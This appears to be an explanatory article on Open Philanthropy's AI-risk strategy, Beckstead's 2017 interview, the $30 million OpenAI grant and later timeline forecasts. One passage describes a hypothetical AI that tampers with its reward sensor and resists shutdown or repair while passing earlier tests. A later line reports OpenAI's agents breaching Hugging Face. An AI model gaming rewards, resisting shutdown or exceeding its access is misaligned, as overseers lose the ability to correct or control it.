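# Nick Beckstead's 2017 account of Open Philanthropy's AI-risk strategy and the grants that followed

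## What Beckstead said in 2017, and what Open Philanthropy had planned

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on where their money can do the most good and recommends grants to them. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, supplies most of the money. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the foundation's giving at more than $5 billion. Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025 because it had come to work for several major donors instead of mainly one. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion by then.

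Nick Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, after a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University and a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In September 2017 he recorded a long interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The episode, Wiblin's *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), came out on 11 October. Both men belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Beckstead was also a trustee of the body that housed 80,000 Hours, so he helped oversee the organisation Wiblin worked for.

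Daniel Dewey was the program officer in charge of AI. Beckstead divided most of his time between grants for biological research and grants to the effective altruism community, and only occasionally worked on wider questions of strategy. He spoke about AI as a well-informed colleague, and did not give a probability or a budget.

By 2020 Beckstead oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. He left in November 2021 to lead the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune in 2022. He and his whole team resigned a year later, when FTX collapsed (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). He later worked as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, then co-founded the Secure AI Project. The California Assembly lists the project among the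 sponsors of SB 53, a bill on disclosure by developers of the most capable AI models.

### The argument from the long-run future

Beckstead's case starts with the claim that nearly all expected well-being lies in the far future, counting everyone who might ever live and weighting each possible future by its likelihood. Our species has existed for a couple of hundred thousand years, but the Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million more, and stars will burn for billions or possibly trillions. A catastrophe that ended civilisation, or threw it permanently off course, would destroy most of that future value, so even slightly reducing the chance of one has a very large expected value. He had defended this view at length in his 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

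One objection is that the missing future people don't count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On this view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and people whose existence depends on our choices get little or no weight. Beckstead illustrated the intuition by saying that if a splendid far future never comes about, nobody will exist who could raise a hand and complain.

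He replied by applying the same test to a bad future. If we prevented a world full of people with terrible lives, nobody could raise a hand to thank us for that either, yet hardly anyone would say we had achieved nothing. In practice, people who like the person-affecting view tend to treat creating a happy life as neutral and creating a wretched one as bad. Beckstead argued that this asymmetry has an absurd result. The happy people who come later don't count in favor of saving the world, but any miserable ones count against it, so leaving present people aside, saving the world is bad.

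That argument counts most against the lopsided version, but Beckstead treated the question as open. He recommended a paper by the philosopher Chris Meacham that tries to repair the view, though he said he had objections to it. The dispute matters less for AI than the thesis title suggests. A catastrophe in the next few decades would harm people who are already alive, so someone who counts only them still has a strong reason to prevent it, but would put the stakes much lower.

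Discounting also makes the future count for less. Economists commonly treat a benefit as worth a fixed percentage less for each year of delay. At one per cent a year, a benefit a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so almost all value falls within the next few centuries or millennia. Beckstead accepted discounting as a rule of thumb for comparing similar goods over decades, since money invested today grows, but rejected it as a claim about what matters, because it implies that a billion years of utopia, a billion years from now, is worth less than a penny.

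Another objection is that nobody can predict the effects of anything over such a long period. Beckstead thought this went too far, because it implies that nothing anyone does could change the odds of nuclear war, an asteroid strike, a doomsday pandemic or an AI disaster. One person may feel powerless against such threats, he argued, but thousands of people working on pandemic preparedness could surely speed up detection and vaccines. He took a milder objection more seriously. People who raise it accept the long-run goal but think the best way to serve it is to give powerful countries better institutions and saner public debate. He called this view plausible and thought its merit depended on how large the catastrophic risks were and how much anyone could reduce them.

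To choose among those risks, he asked which were most likely to derail civilisation, which received the least money and talent, and where there was most to be done. Potential risks from advanced AI, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, ranked among the highest on likelihood and had very little philanthropic support. He believed Open Philanthropy was the largest foundation funding either. He was more guarded on the third question. It is harder to tell whether work on AI or pandemics is succeeding than whether a malaria programme is. He claimed only that preparation could achieve something if there was some chance of transformative AI or devastating engineered pandemics within a couple of decades.

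### Loss of control and concentration of power

Beckstead sorted the dangers of AI into two kinds. The first is loss of control, in which a very powerful system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The second is concentration of power, in which the system does what its users want, but the users are a group with bad intentions toward everyone else, and their lead in AI lets them dominate.

Beckstead left it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain how people could lose control of an AI system. Open Philanthropy's own written plan, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, had given an example in 2016. Engineers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns to behave in whatever way brings the highest numerical reward. A system playing a video game can only raise its reward by playing well.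 A much more capable system, acting in the world, could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then keep people from switching it off or repairing it. Taken literally, its training objective makes this a correct solution. The behaviour might appear only once the system was sophisticated and had wide access to the world, so the system could pass every earlier test.

The plan calls such failures "accident risks" and distinguishes them from "misuse risks". The second category is somewhat broader than Beckstead's concentration of power, since it covers misuse by terrorists as well as authoritarian governments. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, and he reported that the people he consulted disagreed greatly about this.

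Beckstead's more distinctive point was that the two dangers make each other worse. If alignment is hard to solve, and each developer or government fears what a rival would do with a decisive lead, the result is "a recipe for harm". He did not spell out the steps, but Dewey (2017) did in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, explaining that the time and money a developer spends on safety can't also go to racing. Fear of a rival's power is thus a reason to cut safety work, which makes a loss of control more likely. Harder alignment also means that a careful developer loses more ground by doing it properly, which makes it more likely that someone less careful will win.

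A technical fix alone would therefore solve only part of the problem. Beckstead wanted a proposal, acceptable to all the main companies and states, for how to proceed with very powerful AI. He said Open Philanthropy was struggling to find people to work on one.

### Why he came to favour targeted work

An argument for caring about the far future does not by itself justify a focus on AI. Beckstead distinguished targeted interventions, which prepare for one specific problem, from broad ones, which should help in many scenarios, including unforeseen ones. Planning how society should handle powerful AI is targeted. His example of a broad intervention came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. If pundits and governments made precise predictions and were held to account for them, decisions of all kinds might improve. Speeding up economic growth and improving scientific institutions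 are also broad interventions.

Over the years Beckstead had moved towards the targeted end, more in his thinking than in how he spent his time. One reason was that few people were preparing for particular catastrophes, while many, including every company with a product to sell, already wanted faster growth. The main reason, he said, was how the debate about AI had gone. For a time he had waited to hear a "secret argument" from better-informed people, a reason they weren't stating publicly for thinking AI less important than it looked to him, but he had largely not heard one.

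That silence would count for a good deal if the people best placed to produce the argument had looked for it, but the record from 2016 suggests that most had not. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky published the plan. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent ones whom he thought likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Beckstead's experience is some evidence that no simple refutation was circulating among experts, but weaker evidence that none existed.

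He also said that people should favour broad work if they regard the future beyond five or ten years as all unknown unknowns, and targeted work if they think at least a few possibilities are foreseeable enough to prepare for. He had leaned more towards targeted work.

### Faster growth, and when AI might come

Wiblin objected to broad work, saying that general progress also helps people who do harm. Beckstead answered by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Some risks accumulate the longer civilisation stays in a dangerous condition. A world with large nuclear arsenals, for example, runs some chance of war every year, and a world in which many people could make terrible bioweapons would run a yearly risk too. Other risks, which he called step risks, come when society reaches a certain stage of progress, however long it took to get there.

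If the yearly risk is *r*, the dangerous period lasts *T* years and the step risk is *s*, the chance of getting through is (1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *s*). Faster progress shortens *T* but may raise *s*, because society has had less time to prepare. Ignoring the step risk, an invented yearly risk of 0.2 per cent leaves about an 82 per cent chance of getting through a hundred years and about a 90 per cent chance of getting through fifty. If the step risk is 10 per cent at the slower pace, doubling the speed improves the overall chance unless it raises the step risk above roughly 19 per cent.

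Beckstead guessed that faster progress was better on balance. He thought that prosperous, growing societies tend to be more peaceful and readier to compromise, and that very powerful AI, if developed successfully, would solve many of the other risks, though he called this last view very debatable. He did not value speed for its own sake. He and Wiblin discussed *Stubborn Attachments*, a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted to maximise sustainable growth. But Beckstead expected progress to level off eventually, in which case where civilisation ends up matters much more than how soon it gets there.

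Here he made his most direct remark about timelines. He said the case for speed was less clear if AI might come in the next couple of decades, since the world would be less prepared. That was not his main guess (the transcript misprints the word as "gasp"), "but it's a possibility that I think is important to consider". He gave no year or probability. Four years later, by then working directly on AI grants, he and his colleague Asya Bergal were little more specific. In their part of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, they called it plausible that "later this century" AI would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people.

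Asked whether Open Philanthropy should try to slow AI down, Dewey said that it had no good way to do so, given how much money and pressure was behind AI development, and that much safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on.

### The estimate and the plans behind the programme

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. He was moderately confident in this figure, and highly confident that a fuller investigation would give at least 1 per cent. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for instance by greatly speeding up one important science.

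Beckstead began with surveys of experts. In the one he found most useful, leading researchers estimated when there would be a 10 per cent chance of AI able to do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that most of the researchers had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long discussions with three researchers: Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. These three and three others had drawn up a list of the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems might share solutions, and none plainly required decades of trial and error. The group's views suggested a probability of 10 per cent or more.

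Karnofsky acknowledged the weak points himself. The three were his friends, were early in their careers and were not a representative sample, and much of his evidence came from private conversations that readers could not check. In his favour, he had said what would have changed his mind, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He also gave lower odds to another technology, putting the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years at 5 per cent at most.

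Beckstead's remark is broadly consistent with this estimate, since a 10 per cent chance is too low to be anyone's main guess. The 20-year window mattered to Karnofsky because 20 years is soon for a foundation. Philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when it helps a field grow. Without that chance of early arrival, AI would still have been a focus area, but a less urgent one.

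He planned to look for grants of four main kinds, leaving room for anything else that turned up:

- grants to existing organisations and researchers working on AI risk that needed little investigation;
- support for technical work on preventing accidents, through academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops or individual researchers;
- independent analysis of strategy and policy, including how to prevent misuse;
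- "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would know both AI research and its risks well.

The bet he announced for 2016 mainly involved senior staff time. He saw few grants that were ready to make and warned that the organisation might not recommend large sums for a long time.

By the following year, Dewey had turned the estimate into a rule for choosing work. He restated the estimate as a chance above 10 per cent by 2036, fixing the date so that the forecast would not move back each year. One of Open Philanthropy's main criteria was whether a project would be useful if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, arrived within about 20 years. It used this criterion because it increasingly believed that it could make the most difference if AI came early, without assuming that AI would.

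Dewey argued that such a rule did not exclude something as slow as building an academic field, because doctoral students in machine learning already had most of the skills that alignment research needs, and getting them started was among the quickest ways to produce experts. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups led by two senior academics, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and was about to offer its first fellowships for doctoral students. Field building also appealed to Dewey because a funder can measure whether a field is growing, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term course of civilisation. He acknowledged that this measure is indirect, saying it was "not a sure thing" that growing the field was the right strategy.

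The money that went with all this appears in Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*:

| Area | Grants recommended in 2017 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Potential risks from advanced AI | $40 million |
| Scientific research | over $30 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $20 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $15 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $9 million |
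| Effective altruism | $7.5 million |

Karnofsky gave the total as "well over $100 million", not counting about $90 million for GiveWell's recommended charities and related grants. The listed sums add up to roughly $140 million, and a little over a quarter of that went to AI. AI was the largest area of the year, but $30 million of its $40 million was a single grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI. Three grants for technical safety research accounted for another $6.5 million, which left about $3.5 million for everything else in the AI programme, including strategy and policy.

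## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. The grant, $10 million a year for three years, was the foundation's largest for AI that year, but Beckstead did not discuss it in the interview. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

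The grant made up three quarters of that year's AI funding, leaving about $10 million for the rest of the programme. Karnofsky had guessed that AI, biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animal welfare would together receive $70 million to $90 million in 2017. They received about $95 million. Without the OpenAI grant, the total would have been about $65 million, below his range.

### Why a funder wanted a board seat

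Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning because the grant was so large and unusual. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Open Philanthropy counted OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and possibly a company called Vicarious among a small group of organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It expected such laboratories to be essential to reducing the risks. Safety researchers would need to work in them, especially if industry pulled ahead of academia. The laboratories' interest in safety would make the subject more respectable, and they would help shape policy once transformative AI looked close. Open Philanthropy therefore argued that a funder with a close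 tie to one of them could increase the amount of safety work both inside it and elsewhere. The funder would also understand the field better and meet people who could help with its other grants.

OpenAI appealed to Open Philanthropy partly because the two did not think exactly alike. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs needed safeguards against misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to that second view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still expected the two to start from different assumptions, and hoped they would learn from each other.

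Open Philanthropy made such a large grant because AI might arrive early. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research. Because OpenAI had other large donors, Open Philanthropy worried less than usual about providing too much of a grantee's budget.

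Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy intended to review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the leading laboratories, and whether the two organizations still agreed about the risks.

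The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But the case for the grant also depended on Open Philanthropy having influence over OpenAI, which the laboratory's importance did not guarantee. Open Philanthropy wrote much less about this. Karnofsky would be one director among several and would have to rely mainly on persuasion.

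### Personal ties, and the plans of 2016

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI staff read the account before publication.

Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties so readers could allow for them, but the ties still affected the quality of the advice. Its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Amodei had also helped to shape Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, and the possibility that it would arrive early was a main reason for giving so much. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's prospects, but those who worked there were poorly placed to judge impartially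 whether it would listen to an outside funder.

In his 2016 plan, Karnofsky committed to seeking a lot of input and reflecting a good deal before making major grants. Open Philanthropy did consult beyond its own circle, visiting OpenAI, speaking to its leaders, and talking to other AI laboratories and safety organisations, which it did not name. So it technically kept the commitment, though the personal ties are close to the "echo chamber" that Karnofsky had worried about.

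The grant is harder to reconcile with the plan's emphasis on independent analysis. General support for a laboratory building AI fitted only the catch-all among Karnofsky's grant categories. OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, which the plan explicitly covered, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. But the plan also favoured work that would be useful in many different futures, and a close relationship with a leading laboratory could have met that criterion.

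### Did the grant lend approval, or speed up AI?

Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed with observers who thought a board seat was cheap at $30 million, 3 per cent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety project. He was less worried about people who already followed the subject than about a donor who arrived a year later, saw one respected foundation supporting both OpenAI and the established safety groups, and took this for a consensus that OpenAI was reducing the risk.

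Readers objected in comments on the essay. One saw no evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and plenty of money and talent. Another pointed out that a billion dollars in pledges did not necessarily mean OpenAI had a billion dollars. Hoffman replied that the grant looked bad either way. If $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. If it was a little, Open Philanthropy was mostly lending OpenAI its reputation.

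The reader who doubted the pledges had reason to. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, contributed $38 million, KTVU reported. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was almost four fifths of that. The grant's relative size weakens Hoffman's claim that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, but it makes the other half of his argument more serious.

Critics have since argued that OpenAI sped up AI research and drew attention and investment to it, leaving the world less time to prepare, and that Open Philanthropy helped pay for this. Karnofsky responded on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an interview recorded before OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that a company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He called OpenAI's overall effect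 "highly debatable". He added that the grant should be judged separately, because much of its purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

Karnofsky was defending his own decision, which is a reason for caution. But he had no obvious family interest in flattering OpenAI, since his wife had by then helped found its competitor Anthropic. His comparison with a hypothetical replacement company is very hard to check, and it leaves out the possibility that no equally capable replacement would have appeared for some years.

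Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the money, argued that OpenAI had not depended on the grant. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would have failed to start without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and set up a for-profit company before 2019, when it actually did. Other early donors might also have given more. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, had not seemed to need the money when he invited Open Philanthropy to join in. Moskovitz doubted that the grant had sped up AI at all, and hoped it had slowed it down.

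His critics could argue that the grant mattered even if OpenAI would have existed without it, because extra money pays for extra experiments. One critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract a very large investor. The chance of at least one such result in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99^*n*. A laboratory with $1 billion is almost certain to get one, so another $30 million makes no real difference. For a laboratory with only Musk's $38 million, another $30 million would raise the chance from about 32 per cent to about 50 per cent. The odds are invented, but they illustrate that the grant's effect depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could have raised.

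Moskovitz rejected the analogy. As a director of Vicarious, he had watched investors fund a research laboratory because of a good story and small milestones. He also noted that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the rest of its founders' pledges. His point about the pledges looks weaker in hindsight, because Musk left the board in February 2018 after what journalists described as a failed attempt to take control. Moskovitz's broader argument, that a laboratory with OpenAI's staff could have raised $30 million somewhere, is more persuasive. If he is right, the grant probably had little effect on the pace of AI.

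### What Karnofsky did with the seat

Moskovitz described Karnofsky's work as a director only in general terms, saying that he was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally disclose, and said it is hard to establish what would have happened on any board without a particular member.

The grant's effect on OpenAI's safety research is hard to judge. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. This was the kind of work Karnofsky meant to encourage. But Christiano was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and Open Philanthropy had described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, so much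 of the work might have happened anyway.

John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020. The three-year grant ended in 2020, but he stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021, when he resigned because Daniela and Dario Amodei were starting Anthropic, which created a conflict of interest.

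That conflict may have mattered before Karnofsky left. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic went to OpenAI's board with other researchers in 2021 and tried unsuccessfully to push Altman out. Karnofsky was a director for most of that year. An outside director might have been most useful in a dispute over OpenAI's leadership, but his family tie made it very difficult for him to be neutral.

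Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her as his successor and that the seat was permanent. Karnofsky may plausibly have chosen her, but the grant's published terms do not mention a permanent seat. A reader of Loeber's timeline argued that the arrangement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not installed her.

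### The 2023 dismissal and its aftermath

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, and Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed. The directors who remained after the dismissal were Toner, Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Altman returned within days, and only D'Angelo of the four kept his seat. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, a lawyer at a 2026 trial questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and having Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, approve the new one.

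Open Philanthropy no longer had a board seat by then, so the episode is not a direct test of the grant, but it does bear on the theory behind it. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which Karnofsky alone did not have, but after making that decision they could not enforce it against Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner. A funder in 2017 could hardly have foreseen Microsoft's role, but it could have expected a non-profit board to lose power once the laboratory needed far more money than donors could give.

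The trial arose from a 2024 suit in which Musk accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive. An advisory jury sided with Altman in May, and the judge dismissed the claims.

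OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* reports that the foundation received a 26 per cent share, then worth about $130 billion, and that its Safety and Security Committee has direct power over safety decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured regular meetings with the non-profit's board and senior staff. By December 2026 the foundation held $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so no donor could now expect $30 million to buy a say in how it is run.

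Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer much involved in making grants. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so anything he says about OpenAI now comes from an employee of a rival company.

Christiano, by contrast, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, nine years after Open Philanthropy had listed him among its conflicts of interest. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought he could help from inside, which was also Open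 Philanthropy's reason in 2017. But he openly addressed the problem Hoffman had raised, writing that his decision was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

Coefficient Giving now also pays for outside scrutiny. It funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

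## Shorter timelines and spending on technical safety research

Open Philanthropy gave only $6.5 million for technical safety research in 2017. Its main forecaster later moved her estimated dates for transformative AI much earlier, making most of that change between 2020 and 2022. The big increase in technical funding came in 2025, after the organisation's chief executive had said publicly that it was late.

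### Forecasts after 2017

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced its most detailed forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it. Nobody had trained one, so she took reference points from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was that of all animal brains over the whole of evolution. For others, she assumed an artificial network roughly comparable to a brain and varied the length of each training task. She assigned probabilities to the anchors and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

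Two trends then turn a quantity of computation into a date. Better algorithms reduce the amount required, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount a developer can buy:

P(transformative AI by year *t*) = P(*C* / *k*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) × *F*(*t*))

Here *C* is the computation needed with 2020 methods, *k* is the gain from better algorithms since then, *S* is the most anyone would spend on training one system, and *F* is the computation a dollar buys. Cotra put the probability at about 15 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by about 2050. She asked readers not to share the results widely, partly because they did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

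Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance by 2036 from 15 to about 35 per cent and gave even odds by about 2040. Her most important reason for the change was that she now required less of the system. She had pictured one able to do almost everything a scientist working remotely can do. She now thought a system that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon supply the other abilities.

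Even the revised forecast may have been too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged the premises of Cotra's 2020 report impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the review says Cotra more or less predicted the boom in data centres and attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed gains of about 30 per cent a year, relying mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, while the review put the true rate at 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than four and the second by more than 240.

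Beckstead published his own probabilities in September 2022, when he ran the FTX Future Fund. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views on AI. According to a footnote, the starting probabilities were Beckstead's and not necessarily his team's. He gave a 20 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. If it arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15 per cent chance that loss of control would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. The announcement also included concentration of power, the other danger he had named in 2017, but gave no probability for it.

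Beckstead gave no figure for 2036, but he described his forecast as roughly a trapezoid running to 2100, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end. A straight-line decline of that size implies about 13 per cent by the start of 2036, matches his 20 per cent for 2043, and reaches 50 per cent in the early 2080s. So five years after the interview, his implied figure for 2036 was close to Karnofsky's 2016 estimate and far below Cotra's latest one. He wrote that progress in deep learning had impressed him too much to rule out success within five to ten years, but that no argument for such an early date had moved him far from his other models.

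| Forecast | What had to arrive | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI with effects comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | at least 10% | not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | software able to make the world economy grow about ten times faster | about 15% | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | as in 2020, but automating AI research would be enough to start it | about 35% | about 2040 |
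| Beckstead, 2022 | AI able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or an equally profound change | about 13% (implied) | early 2080s (implied) |

FTX collapsed before the fund could pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) held a smaller contest in its place, with $225,000 in prizes and the same question about 2043.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that the 2016 estimate had felt very bold at the time, but that such early views now seemed "accurate or even conservative". They cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users' median date for artificial general intelligence was then June 2033. Nobody can properly score a claim of "at least 10 per cent by 2036" before 2036, and the words "at least" make it hard to fault for being too low. But a median of 2033 puts the event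 before 2036, which Karnofsky had thought less likely than not.

Berger was more self-critical a year later, writing in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had, and that he had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down. By the autumn, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) described transformative AI as possible within the next few years.

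### Did long timelines decide who got money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the forecasts did real damage. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the alignment problem. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that two mistaken beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding: that AI was probably more than 30 years away, and that the chance of its ruining humanity was below 10 per cent. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. In his view, conceding a 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive early did not excuse them. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10 per cent chance that the ship will go down within a week.

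Several people answered him. One had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Beckstead's old employer, and listed eight median dates for artificial general intelligence, five of which were 2034 or earlier. Another respondent, in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because many staff thought they could do more good in them. Dewey had stated the same rule publicly in 2017, so the defence predates the criticism.

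A third respondent remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They wanted secrecy because they feared that discussing short timelines publicly would attract others to build AI. This is one person's memory, and nobody can check it. If it is accurate, some insiders were keeping quiet about a reason to worry more about AI, the opposite of the "secret argument" for worrying less that Beckstead had waited for and never heard.

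The replies answer the charge about the grants' purpose better than they answer the charge about conviction. An organisation can aim every grant at an early date and still spend too little, or search too slowly, because its leaders don't quite believe in that date. Berger's letter is evidence of this. He had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health, was at first sceptical of the AI work, and became chief executive in 2023. Yudkowsky also has an interest, since MIRI was one of the applicants.

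### From mathematics to tests of existing models

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more than half the total of its three technical grants that year, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A year earlier it had given MIRI only $500,000. At the time, it doubted MIRI's approach, found the quality of the research hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

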